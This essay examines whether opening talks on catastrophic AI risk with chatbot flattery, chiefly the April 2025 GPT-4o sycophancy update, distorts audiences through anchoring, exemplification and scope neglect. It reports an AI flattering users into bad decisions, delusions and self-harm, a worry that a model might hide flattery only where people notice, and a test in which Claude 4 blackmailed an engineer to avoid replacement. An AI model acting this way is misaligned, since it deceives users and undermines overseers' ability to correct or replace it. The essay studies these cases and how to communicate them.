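# Opening the case for catastrophic AI risk with chatbot flattery: anchoring, scope neglect and trivialization

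## What is the flattery-first opening, and what is the worry about it?

A flattery-first opening is an explanation of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) that begins with chatbots flattering their users and builds up to catastrophe. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when a truthful answer would not. The opening appeals to speakers because most listeners have encountered sycophancy themselves. The worry is that flattery is mild and often funny, so an audience that starts there may keep thinking of AI risk as minor. When the speaker later turns to human extinction, listeners may think the risk is exaggerated or fail to grasp its scale.

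Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harms. It includes existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. An engineered disease that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity would survive and could recover. Speakers who open with chatbot flattery are usually building toward existential risk, so the gap between their first example and their conclusion is about as large as it could be.

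### How training can reward flattery

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers first train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. This model writes fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant, so developers commonly train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first rate answers, often by picking the better of two. Developers use those ratings to train a separate program, the reward model, to predict how people would score new answers. The chatbot then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

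This procedure measures approval. Approval usually goes along with accuracy, because people dislike wrong answers when they notice them, but not always. Suppose raters prefer the flattering version of an answer 55% of the time. The reward model learns to score flattery slightly higher, and training repeatedly pushes the chatbot towards the higher score. A slight preference among raters can therefore make the chatbot flatter users consistently.

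Time describes research in which participants rated flattering responses as higher in quality and wanted more of them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, cites a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic that found a similar tendency in models trained on human preferences. The study used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanoes form mountains. The models often favoured a convincingly written answer that affirmed the user's mistake over a more accurate one that contradicted it. Accuracy is still rewarded, but people only have to prefer flattery some of the time for training to reinforce it.

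### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has itself described the best-known case. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it finished the next day. The update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective, according to OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Instead, the updated model praised nearly everything. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates OpenAI's account to the night of April 29.

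Simon Willison, in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, describes a favourite example from Reddit. A user had pitched a business selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea genius, praised the thought put into production, safety and marketing, and, by the user's account, recommended investing $30,000 in it. ChatGPT also responded to ordinary requests with flattery. Sharon Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, recalls asking for feedback on an outline and being told her material was "a game-changer". She enjoyed this until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

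The fuller explanation came on May 2, in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals at once (whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them), and how it weights them shapes the resulting model. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A customer tapping a thumb in the middle of a conversation has more reason to reward a pleasant reply than a hired rater carefully comparing two answers. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, in a comment that *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reprints.

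OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour prohibited sycophancy, but the company had no pre-release test that tracked it. The update did well on the tests OpenAI did have, and the small number of users who tried it liked it, as people tend to like being flattered. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company relied on the favourable results and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

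Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. The flattering model had been in general use for about four days, in a product that 500 million people used each week. Some observers blamed a line in the old system prompt that told the model to match the user's "vibe". Willison at first found that plausible, then added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the line was not the cause. That leaves training as the leading explanation, but this account comes from OpenAI itself and is hedged with "may have" and "likely". Three months later, Georgetown Law observed that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside to verify them.

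### From flattery to catastrophe in five sentences

A speaker can turn all this into an argument about the future in under a minute. A typical version goes roughly like this:

> A chatbot has probably told you that a mediocre idea was brilliant. Nobody at the company wanted that, and the company's own rules forbade it, but training rewards the answers people rate highly, and people rate praise highly. The developers got something close to what they aimed for but different, and found out only after millions of people were using it. The same mismatch could occur in a system far more capable than we are, one that runs companies and laboratories and can resist being switched off.

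Communicators have decent reasons to like the flattery-first opening. Listeners can supply evidence from their own experience. Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that her team began studying the subject after noticing that more and more people around them were asking AI for relationship advice and were sometimes misled because it took their side. Fewer listeners may recognize the problem over time, though. In figures that Willison quotes from May 2026, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in only 9% of the conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance, although the share rose to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. These figures cover one company's own product and come from its own automatic classifier, but they suggest that a speaker can no longer assume every listener has encountered sycophancy recently.

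The opening also uses a real event, an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI shipped by mistake and then publicly explained. A sceptical listener can dismiss a rebellious machine as a film plot, and can object that researchers staged the situations behind many laboratory findings, but neither objection applies to this update.

The fault comes from the training method, so the speaker is not generalizing from a typo in somebody's code. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers build and train models. In the same article Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made the point that the five sentences above mainly rely on. He was concerned that OpenAI had released a product whose aims were clearly not the ones the company intended. He added that a developer who tells a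 model to stop flattering might only teach it to stop flattering where people will notice. Whether any of this supports a conclusion about catastrophe is a separate question of logic.

Real explanations seldom go all the way from chatbot flattery to catastrophic risk in a single piece. Adler comes closest in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*. He begins with ChatGPT's recent misbehaviour and describes a fear it gave him, that preventing AI misbehaviour might be far harder than today's world can manage. He then explains that OpenAI had not run the tests that would have shown its model "deceiving users with false flattery". But he opens with serious harm rather than comic flattery, since his first examples are users whom the chatbot encouraged in grand delusions and self-harm.

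Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and a prominent voice on its dangers, used a shorter version of this opening on a podcast with a large audience in December 2025. He said he had to lie to chatbots to get honest feedback, because a chatbot that knew who he was would try to please him. Panda (2025), in *'It is sycophantic, it's going to lie,' said AI godfather Yoshua Bengio*, reports that he called this "a real example of misalignment", the field's term for a system that pursues something other than what people intend. The harm he linked to it in that report was emotional dependence on chatbots, which is far less severe than extinction.

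The order can also be reversed. An article in Fortune (2025) first gives Bengio's "early warning signs" of dangerous AI, including a test scenario in which Anthropic's Claude 4 chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and then uses the ChatGPT update as a familiar illustration. This is closer to a catastrophe-first opening, an explanation that starts with the catastrophic claim and uses present faults, if at all, as illustrations. It is the natural alternative to the flattery-first opening, since a speaker can use the same material in either order.

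### Four claims inside the worry

People tend to voice the worry as one complaint, that opening with a small problem like chatbot flattery will lead the audience to think of AI risk as small. This complaint contains at least four psychological claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

One worry is about anchoring, the pull of a previously considered value on a later estimate. Listeners who spend several minutes on chatbot flattery may form a rough sense of how much harm AI does, then keep their estimate of how much harm it could do too close to that. Because flattery doesn't give listeners a number, anchoring would have to work on a vaguer impression. An experimenter could test this by giving listeners different openings and then asking all of them for the probability of an AI catastrophe, or for the number of deaths they would expect from one.

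Another claim is about the listener's feelings. Scope neglect is the tendency for concern, or willingness to pay, to grow very little when the number of victims grows greatly. A listener can accept that extinction would kill eight billion people and feel about as troubled as if it would kill eight thousand. The weaker version of the claim is that opening with flattery leaves scope neglect unchanged, and the stronger version is that it makes scope neglect worse, because the listener's concern stays at the mild level that flattery prompted. Only the stronger version is an objection to flattery in particular. If listeners show as much scope neglect when the speaker opens with extinction, then scope neglect gives the speaker no reason to open that way.

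Another worry is trivialization, in which people come to see a problem as unimportant because of the tone in which someone presented it. Winecoff (2025) raised a version of this worry in *Artificial Sweeteners*, within weeks of the update. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Winecoff objected that treating the problem as irritating cheerfulness played down its potential seriousness. She meant the seriousness of flattery itself, which reporters have linked to delusions and to at least one death. The flattery-first worry extends her point to everything the speaker says afterwards. Goldman's article shows how easily a light tone can prevail. She quotes Adler on how hard it is to give a model the precise values one wants, but ends with a joke about ChatGPT admiring her outfit.

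The speed of the repair may have a similar effect. Writing about Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, the essayist Gwern remarked that one man's warning shot is another man's "easily patched minor bug". A listener who learns that OpenAI withdrew the flattering model within days could well conclude that the flattery was just a minor bug.

The remaining claim is that the opening can make listeners trust the speaker less. Regardless of how much harm they expect from AI or how seriously they take flattery, listeners may feel that the speaker led them from a harmless anecdote to the end of the world by a route they did not agree to, and think less of the speaker for it. Testing this claim means measuring whether listeners find the speaker honest and competent, and whether they would listen to the same person again. An opening could raise listeners' estimates of the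 danger and still reduce their trust in the speaker, and a study that measured only those estimates would miss the loss of trust.

Distinguishing these claims is useful because each would require a different fix. If the comic tone is the problem, a speaker could still open with flattery but choose a more serious example. Listeners who object to the size of the jump from flattery to catastrophe would still need to see the steps in between.

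No known experiment has compared a flattery-first opening with any other. The evidence on all four claims therefore comes from related subjects, such as number estimates, charitable giving, humour in public messages and warnings about climate change. How well that evidence applies to chatbots is debatable.

All four claims are about presentation, and each could be true whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is one in three or one in a million. A clumsy opening can make a sound argument look silly, and a skillful one can persuade an audience of a conclusion the evidence does not support. Listeners' reactions are therefore a reason to keep or drop the opening, but they are not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

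## Does a mild first example anchor people's estimate of the danger?

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. Participants then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from the number on the wheel. The median estimate was 25% among those who got a 10 and 45% among those who got a 65, even though the number was irrelevant to the question. Paying people for accurate answers did not reduce the effect.

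People also anchor on values they have worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and the other saw the same numbers in descending order. Five seconds is too short to finish the multiplication, so students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest. The median guess was 512 for the ascending sequence and 2,250 for the descending one.

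A flattery-first opening looks a little like the ascending sequence, because the listener gets the small terms first and has to project where they lead. But the students who started with the big numbers also guessed too low, by a factor of about 18, since the correct answer was 40,320. If the analogy holds, opening with a graver example would raise listeners' estimates but could still leave them far too low.

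How far it holds depends on what causes anchoring, and psychologists have been arguing about that for fifty years.

### Three accounts of the cause

Tversky and Kahneman themselves explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move towards values that seem more reasonable, and stop too soon. Suppose someone thinks that any figure from 20% to 50% is plausible for African countries' share of United Nations membership. She stops at around 20% if she starts from 10%, and at around 50% if she starts from 65%.

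But anchors also affect estimates when people have no reason to adjust away from them. Strack and Mussweiler's *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* cites an experiment in which anchors between $65,900 and $83,900 influenced estimates for a house listed at $74,900. All of those prices were believable, so a person who started from any of them could have kept it as their estimate. More recently, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reported no evidence that people adjust in a single direction from an anchor.

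In 1997, Strack and Mussweiler proposed a different explanation, called selective accessibility. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, you imagine a river of about that length and think of facts that fit, such as that it runs most of the way down the United States. If the question mentions 200 miles, you only need to think about the size of Louisiana. Either way, the facts you thought of are fresher in your mind, so you use them when you estimate the length.

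Response times gave this account some support. In an experiment with 67 students, a plausible anchor made the comparison slower and the estimate that followed faster, as if people had already done some of the thinking the estimate required. Absurd anchors, such as a length of 45,000 kilometres for the river Elbe, also shifted estimates, although students could reject them quickly without thinking much about the river.

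According to the selective accessibility account, anchoring works through the facts that come to mind, so a first example should affect a later estimate only if those facts are useful for it. Strack and Mussweiler tested this by asking students whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, or than 25 metres. Some then estimated its height and others its width. (Other students were asked about width first, or about Cologne Cathedral.) When both questions were about the same dimension, the high-anchor and low-anchor groups' estimates differed by 1.75 standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. When the dimension changed, the difference fell to 0.24. These figures are rough, with only eight students in each condition, but the drop is large. Chatbot flattery and human extinction have much less in common than height and width, so an opening example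 of flattery may have little anchoring effect on estimates of extinction risk.

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon offered a different explanation in 2012, which they called scale distortion. In their account, an anchor changes how people use a scale without changing their idea of the thing they are judging. Someone who has just thought about a small weight will feel that 1,000 pounds is very heavy, so she will guess a lower number for a giraffe's weight than she otherwise would, even though she imagines the giraffe as the same size. Frederick and Mochon found that the distortion was limited to the scale people had been using and did not carry over to related judgments on similar scales.

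If anchors work by distorting the response scale, a mild opening could lower the number a listener writes on a questionnaire without changing what she believes about AI. But there is evidence against scale distortion as a general explanation of anchoring. *Anchoring without scale distortion* reports an experiment in which people saw an anchor, answered twelve questions about other values on the same scale, and then made their estimate. If scale distortion were the explanation, those twelve values should have distorted the scale again. Yet the original anchor still had its effect, while the number people had considered immediately before the estimate had little.

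*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) says that psychologists still lack a complete explanation of anchoring, and proposes a reluctance to give extreme answers as another possible cause. Frederick and Mochon (2013), in *Anchoring in sequential judgments*, conclude that anchoring outside the standard experiment occurs under narrower conditions than some theories imply, but broader conditions than others do. An opening example of chatbot flattery could therefore have some effect on people's estimate of the danger, though none of the three accounts gives much reason to expect a large one.

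### Measuring the pull

Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, worked out in 1995 how to put a figure on anchoring. They first had a calibration group estimate a set of quantities with no anchor at all. From those answers they took a low anchor, at the 15th percentile, and a high one, at the 85th, so that 15% of the unprompted estimates fell below the low anchor and 85% fell below the high one. Other participants then judged whether the true value was above or below one of these anchors and made their own estimate. The anchoring index compares the two groups:

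> anchoring index = (median estimate of the high-anchor group − median estimate of the low-anchor group) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the groups' estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

Suppose an experimenter asks one group whether the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above or below 2%, and another group whether it is above or below 42%. The first group's median estimate is 6% and the second's is 26%. The estimates are 20 points apart and the anchors 40 points apart, so the anchoring index is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5, which means the median estimate rose by half a point for each extra point in the anchor.

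Real experiments can produce effects of about that size. When people estimated the length of the Mississippi, anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles produced median estimates of 300 and 1,500 miles, an anchoring index of about 0.62. The index for the wheel-of-fortune experiment is about 0.36.

The index can't be calculated for the flattery case. Calculating it requires two anchors measured in the same units as the estimate, and a story about a chatbot praising a silly business plan provides no such value.

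### Where anchoring replicates and where it does not

Anchoring in its standard form has held up extremely well when other researchers repeated it, unlike many famous findings in psychology, which have shrunk or disappeared. In *Investigating variation in replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated thirteen well-known effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American. They tested anchoring with four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, which asked for the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. Anchoring appeared on all four questions in all 36 samples.

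The effects were also very large. Klein and his colleagues measured them with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers within the groups. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large, and the four anchoring questions produced effects between 1.17 and 2.42. In the same project, a test of whether glimpsing the American flag makes people more conservative found an effect of 0.03, compared with 0.50 in the original experiment.

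The effect may be that large partly because of the procedure. The replication team gave people the anchor and asked only for an estimate, without first asking whether the true value was higher or lower, and a number presented that way can look like a hint. The original figure of 0.93 is also an average over fifteen questions from a differently designed experiment, so we can't safely conclude that anchoring has become stronger. Still, if you are given a number for the quantity you are about to estimate, it will almost certainly affect your answer.

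In 2008 Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich tested whether a number that merely happens to be present can shift an estimate. They told 207 people about a new smartphone and asked what share of its sales would be in the United States. The average answer was 58.1% when the phone was called the P97 and 51.9% when it was called the P17. This would be alarming if it were true, because any stray number could then bias an unrelated judgment.

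This incidental anchoring effect probably isn't real. When a later project put the question to 6,826 people, the averages were 49.9% for the P97 and 49.0% for the P17, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Eleven of the research sites used pen and paper, as the original study had, and there the average was very slightly lower for the P97. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists this attempt and one other, and marks both as failures. The other, *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?*, describes three studies of price estimates, none of which found significant incidental anchoring, although standard anchoring was robust. It concludes that people have to think explicitly about an anchor before it can influence them.

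One apparent exception is an analysis of 1,477 auctioned classic cars, in which the price bid for one car influenced the price of the next, even though the next was a different vintage. Replication Index, a blog that checks the statistics of published psychology, examined a set of anchoring studies and estimated a 76% risk that a significant result among them was a false positive, but it singled out the car analysis as much stronger evidence. Bidders pay close attention to prices, which may be why this incidental anchor worked when the name of a phone did not.

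### Can flattery be an anchor?

These results make it hard to argue that a mild first example literally anchors people's estimate of the danger. A speaker describing the flattering GPT-4o update may mention four days, 500 million users, or the $30,000 that ChatGPT reportedly advised somebody to put into a joke product. Listeners don't compare these incidental numbers with the probability of a catastrophe, and the phone experiments suggest that the numbers shouldn't affect their estimate of it.

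The auction suggests how a speaker might create a real anchor by accident, though few speakers do. Suppose he asks the audience how many people have been seriously harmed by flattering chatbots, waits while they think of a figure, and then asks how many people AI could kill. They would have considered one quantity of harm just before estimating another, and the first could well lower the second.

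An explicit probability would be an even stronger anchor. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack's *Anchoring effect* cites a 1989 study by Scott Plous in which anchoring affected estimates even on a question as grave as the likelihood of nuclear war. Asking an audience whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above or below 1% would therefore probably lower their estimates more than telling them stories about flattery.

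Anchoring could even push estimates up. Maya Bar-Hillel let people bet either on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of seven reds in a row is 48%, slightly less than the 50% chance on the single draw. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the 90% and don't adjust down far enough.

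The argument from flattery to catastrophe also has several steps that must all hold. If a listener gives each of five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five is about 33%. But if she anchors on the 80%, she may conclude that catastrophe is more likely than not. In that case, the argument's step-by-step structure inflates her estimate of the danger, and the mildness of the first step has little to do with it.

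A mild example could still be harmful, because beliefs can shift without any number being involved. Anchoring research provides some evidence of this. In 1984 George Quattrone and his colleagues randomly assigned people essays for or against SALT II, an arms control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the essays influenced people's opinions of the treaty. But people may simply have found the essays' arguments persuasive. If an anecdote about a chatbot shapes what listeners expect from AI, other theories explain it better than anchoring does.

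### One case that stands for the whole problem

The media psychologist Dolf Zillmann developed exemplification theory to explain how individual cases in the news shape people's view of an issue. If a report on crime contains some statistics and the story of one victim, readers remember the victim. When they later judge how common or serious the crime is, they rely on the cases they remember and give the statistics too little weight.

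Zillmann and Rhonda Gibson published the most relevant experiment in 1994. They wrote several versions of a magazine report on carjacking, with victims whose injuries ranged from slight to fatal. Readers who saw the fatal cases tended to overestimate how often carjackings end in death, so the severity of the examples affected how severe they thought the whole problem was.

Opening with flattery would produce the same error in reverse. The listener remembers a chatbot calling a terrible idea genius, and this becomes her picture of AI going wrong. Everything else the speaker mentions is abstract by comparison. Most listeners can picture a fawning chatbot much more easily than losing control of a civilization. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people can grossly underestimate a risk when its dangers are hard to conceive of or don't come to mind.

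Exemplification fits the case better than anchoring because it needs no number and no explicit comparison. It also allows for a delay. An anchor is usually a matter of two questions in quick succession, whereas a memorable story can still be shaping someone's view of AI next month. (Research on charitable giving contains a similar idea, that people value a large group by picturing one typical member.)

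The carjacking experiment shows that an unrepresentative case can distort people's idea of what is typical. For the worry about flattery to be right, a mild first example would also have to distort their idea of what is possible. People naturally use a fatal carjacking to judge how bad carjackings are, because it is one. Flattery is an example of AI misbehaving, but not of an AI catastrophe. A listener could therefore conclude that AI faults are usually mild, which is a fair description of the ones she has met, and still have an open mind about the worst that AI could do.

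### Catastrophe made small, or catastrophe made absurd

Exemplification assumes that people see the larger problem as resembling the example, but sometimes they see it as unlike the example. In 1958 Sherif, Taub and Hovland had people lift a series of weights and judge how heavy each one was, then introduced a reference weight. When the reference was about as heavy as the heaviest weight in the series, people began to judge the other weights as heavier, and so closer to the reference. Psychologists call this assimilation. When the reference was far heavier than any of them, people judged the others as lighter, which psychologists call contrast.

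Strack and Mussweiler produced both effects in an anchoring experiment with 32 students. They asked whether the average winter temperature in the Antarctic was higher or lower than a given figure, either −20°C or −50°C. Students who then estimated the Antarctic temperature gave colder answers after the colder figure, while those who estimated the temperature in Hawaii gave warmer ones. The pattern was the same but weaker when students were asked when Aristotle was born and then asked about Immanuel Kant. Each condition again had only eight students, but Strack and Mussweiler cite earlier work consistent with their results. In that work, people who had been thinking of a moderately ferocious animal judged another animal to be more like it, while people who had been thinking of an extremely ferocious animal judged the other animal to be less like it.

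A talk about AI risk can fail in opposite ways through assimilation and contrast. With assimilation, the listener thinks of catastrophe as flattery on a larger scale. She imagines chatbots giving bad advice to more people, or companies making worse decisions because their software agrees with everything. She may accept the whole argument and still think the danger is regrettable but manageable.

With contrast, the listener recognizes how big the claimed catastrophe is, because everyone dying looks enormous next to a chatbot being too nice. This becomes a problem for the speaker if she also decides that anything so extreme must be absurd. She may then think less of the speaker as well.

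Flattery is so much milder than extinction that contrast seems likely, but the difference in severity isn't the only thing that matters. According to Brewer and Chapman's *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards* (2003), the two models that researchers most often use to explain contrast rely on categorization. People tend to assimilate two things they put in the same category, whereas if they put them in different categories, the first becomes a standard for judging the second. The hazards in a talk about AI aren't already sorted into categories, so the effect depends a lot on how the speaker presents them.

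A speaker who stresses that flattery and catastrophe have the same cause, a system that has learned something other than what its developers intended, invites listeners to put them in one category, which makes assimilation more likely and contrast less likely. Telling the flattery story as a warm-up and then changing the subject to extinction invites listeners to separate the two, which makes contrast more likely. Distance in time may also matter. In another experiment that Strack and Mussweiler describe, people who thought about a good or bad event in their recent past judged their present well-being in line with it, but thinking about an event from long ago produced contrast. Listeners who think of catastrophe as belonging to a remote future might similarly separate it from today's chatbots.

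### How to tell which one is happening

Asking listeners how likely they think an AI catastrophe is would not distinguish contrast from assimilation. Contrast should lower their estimate, because it makes the scenario sound absurd. Assimilation could lower it too, because a listener who expects AI to go wrong only in minor ways will give a low probability to anything worse.

The number of deaths people expect is more informative, as long as the speaker hasn't already told them the answer. Suppose researchers play three groups different versions of a short talk. One opens with chatbot flattery, another with a much more serious fault, such as a medical system that hides its mistakes from doctors, and the third with neutral facts about computers. All three then describe AI systems that run companies and laboratories and stop obeying their owners, without saying what happens next. Listeners estimate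 how many people would die if AI systems did this and, separately, how likely they are to do it.

If assimilation occurs, the flattery group should expect fewer deaths than either the neutral group or the group that heard about the medical system. If contrast occurs, the flattery group should expect more deaths than the neutral group but rate the whole scenario as less likely. The flattery group should also expect more deaths than the medical group, because the medical example is closer to the catastrophe and so should make the catastrophe stand out less.

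Researchers would need to look beyond the averages, because the opening could distort nearly everyone's estimate without changing the mean. This could happen if half of the flattery group assimilated, moving their estimates towards flattery, and the other half contrasted, moving theirs away. A wider spread of estimates in that group would be a clue. Researchers could also ask listeners afterwards what flattery and the scenario have in common. Those who name a shared cause should be the ones who assimilated, and those who can think of nothing should be the ones who contrasted.

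## Why does human extinction not feel vastly worse than a small harm?

Even a listener who estimates the danger from AI correctly may not feel how large it is. Psychologists and economists have studied such scope neglect for decades, often by asking people what they would pay to prevent harms of different sizes.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known demonstration of scope neglect came from research for a legal fight. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to calculate the damages using contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something that has no market price. The company hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to investigate whether such surveys give valid answers.

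Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, gave people at two shopping malls a questionnaire about migrating waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil. Wire nets over the ponds would keep the birds out. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. On average, the groups offered to pay $80, $78 and $88 for the nets, and the median offer was $25 in every group. The average offer was only 10% higher for a hundred times as many birds, and that difference was not statistically significant.

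There are two reasons for caution. Exxon stood to gain from a result that discredited the method, and the team discarded 29% of the answers, including refusals to name a figure and zeros from people who objected to the question, although it reports that other ways of cleaning the data led to the same conclusions. But Desvousges wrote in a later preface that the result surprised him, because he had expected the survey to pass this simple test. A companion survey comparing the effects of small oil spills with those of all oil spills produced similar results.

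People also undervalue large numbers of human lives, as Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues found in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997). They asked 54 students to imagine being officials in a small developing country who had to choose between programmes. Two would each supply enough clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these separately with a transport or employment programme at home, on a scale from −6 to +6 where positive numbers favoured the refugees.

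The small camp scored 0.45 and the large camp −0.20, although most students understood that both programmes would save the same number of people. When asked directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger one. Preferring the smaller camp could be sensible, since cholera might spread back more easily through a crowded one, but only seven students mentioned contagion, and several of those used it to argue for the larger camp.

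In the refugee experiment, unlike the bird survey, the number of lives saved stayed the same and the number at risk changed. Saving 4,500 people feels like solving much of the problem when 11,000 are at risk, but very little of it when 250,000 are. In another of the team's studies, people also seemed to value each life less when a disease had more potential victims. They wanted a treatment to save many more lives before it earned a fixed sum of funding.

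### Why the numbers have so little effect

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that people who answer the bird question imagine something like a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil. Their offer expresses how that image makes them feel, not how much they value a quantity of birds. Since the image contains one bird whether 2,000 or 200,000 are dying, the offer hardly changes. Kahneman and his colleagues call this valuation by prototype, the prototype being the typical member that stands in for the whole set.

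The idea also explains findings unrelated to wildlife. People who sit through an unpleasant film or a painful medical procedure later judge the episode by how bad a typical moment was, and largely ignore how long it lasted. In one survey that Kahneman and colleagues cite, residents of four western American states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas there than to protect one. In another experiment, multiplying the number of human lives saved by ten had no effect on what people would pay.

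Paul Slovic, a psychologist who has spent much of his career on how people perceive risk, emphasizes numbing instead. Slovic (2006), in *Psychic Numbing and Genocide*, asks why people who would go to great lengths to rescue one person in need become indifferent to the same person as "one of many" in a much greater problem. His explanation starts from the senses. A candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room and almost none in a bright one, and nineteenth-century researchers found that the more intense a stimulus is, the more it has to change before people notice. Psychologists often describe this with a power function, which one can apply to deaths:

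> perceived size = k × (number of deaths)^β

Here k is a constant that sets the scale. If β is 1, twice as many deaths seem twice as bad, and if β is below 1, each additional death adds less than the one before. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite a study of how people perceive the death tolls of wars in which β was 0.32. With that value, a war that kills ten times as many people seems only about twice as large. A toll of eight billion deaths would seem about 83 times as large as a toll of eight thousand, although it is a million times as many.

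That last figure is only an illustration, since no war in history comes near eight billion deaths. But it shows how the two explanations differ. If people respond only to a prototype, the number of victims should make no difference, whereas if numbing is the cause, extinction should still feel considerably worse than a local disaster, though far less than proportionately. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reviews evidence of a worse pattern than either explanation predicts, in which compassion sometimes falls as the number of victims rises.

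Numbing also depends on how the deaths are presented. In the study of wars, β rose from 0.32 to 0.99 when people saw the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, which nearly removed the distortion. This suggests that people are not simply unable to respond to large losses of life. A British Academy article proposes that they judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across, which would allow presentation to matter. Small tolls are common and huge ones rare, so the comparison separates five deaths from fifty much better than five million from fifty million, and people have no example of human extinction to use in it.

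Christopher Hsee, a judgment and decision-making researcher, has studied evaluability, which is how easily people can tell whether a value is high or low. Someone who reads only that 200,000 birds die each year may have no idea whether that is a lot unless she also knows how many birds there are or how many die of other causes. Kahneman and colleagues draw on Hsee's work to explain why the difference between 20,000 and 200,000 birds makes little impression unless people see both numbers.

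Evaluability explains the bird survey well, but it is a weaker explanation for how people respond to extinction. People know that a human death toll can't be larger than "all of humanity". The other losses from extinction are hard to evaluate, such as the lives of people who would otherwise have been born over the next hundred thousand years.

### The economists' reply

Supporters of contingent valuation have long replied that the bird result came from a poor survey and that better ones find sensitivity to scope. Two prominent supporters, Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell, reported a study of the risk from chlorinated drinking water. People offered $3.78 for a programme to reduce the risk, and $15.23 when it would prevent 600 times as many deaths. Carson also worked on a survey about chemical pollution near Los Angeles, in which people offered more to restore four species than to restore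 two.

Kahneman and colleagues found neither study persuasive. A fourfold rise in payment for a 600-fold rise in risk is still a very flat response, equivalent to a β of about 0.22 in the formula above. In the Los Angeles survey, the smaller version covered two obscure fish and the larger version added the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon, so people may have paid more because they like those birds.

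More recent evidence partly supports the economists. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) reports four studies with 2,045 people in which offers to donate did not increase with the size of the group in need. A fifth study, with 537 people, used a contingent valuation survey instead of asking for donations, and the offers did respond to scope. Kevin Boyle, who had worked on the bird survey, pointed out in a foreword to its 2010 edition that people in a shop see the alternatives next to each other, but each person in the survey saw only one number. Surveys that let people choose between several levels of damage tend to find more sensitivity to scope, although Boyle added that testing for it remained difficult.

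Much of this dispute is about what counts as sensitivity. Economists usually test whether people offer detectably more for a larger good, and a careful survey can often pass. Kahneman and his colleagues favour a stricter test, in which the offers must add up. What people would pay for two lakes should equal what they would pay for one, plus what they would pay for the second if they already had the first. They expected surveys to keep failing this test. So complete indifference to numbers, as in the bird survey, is probably extreme, while concern that grows much too slowly is common.

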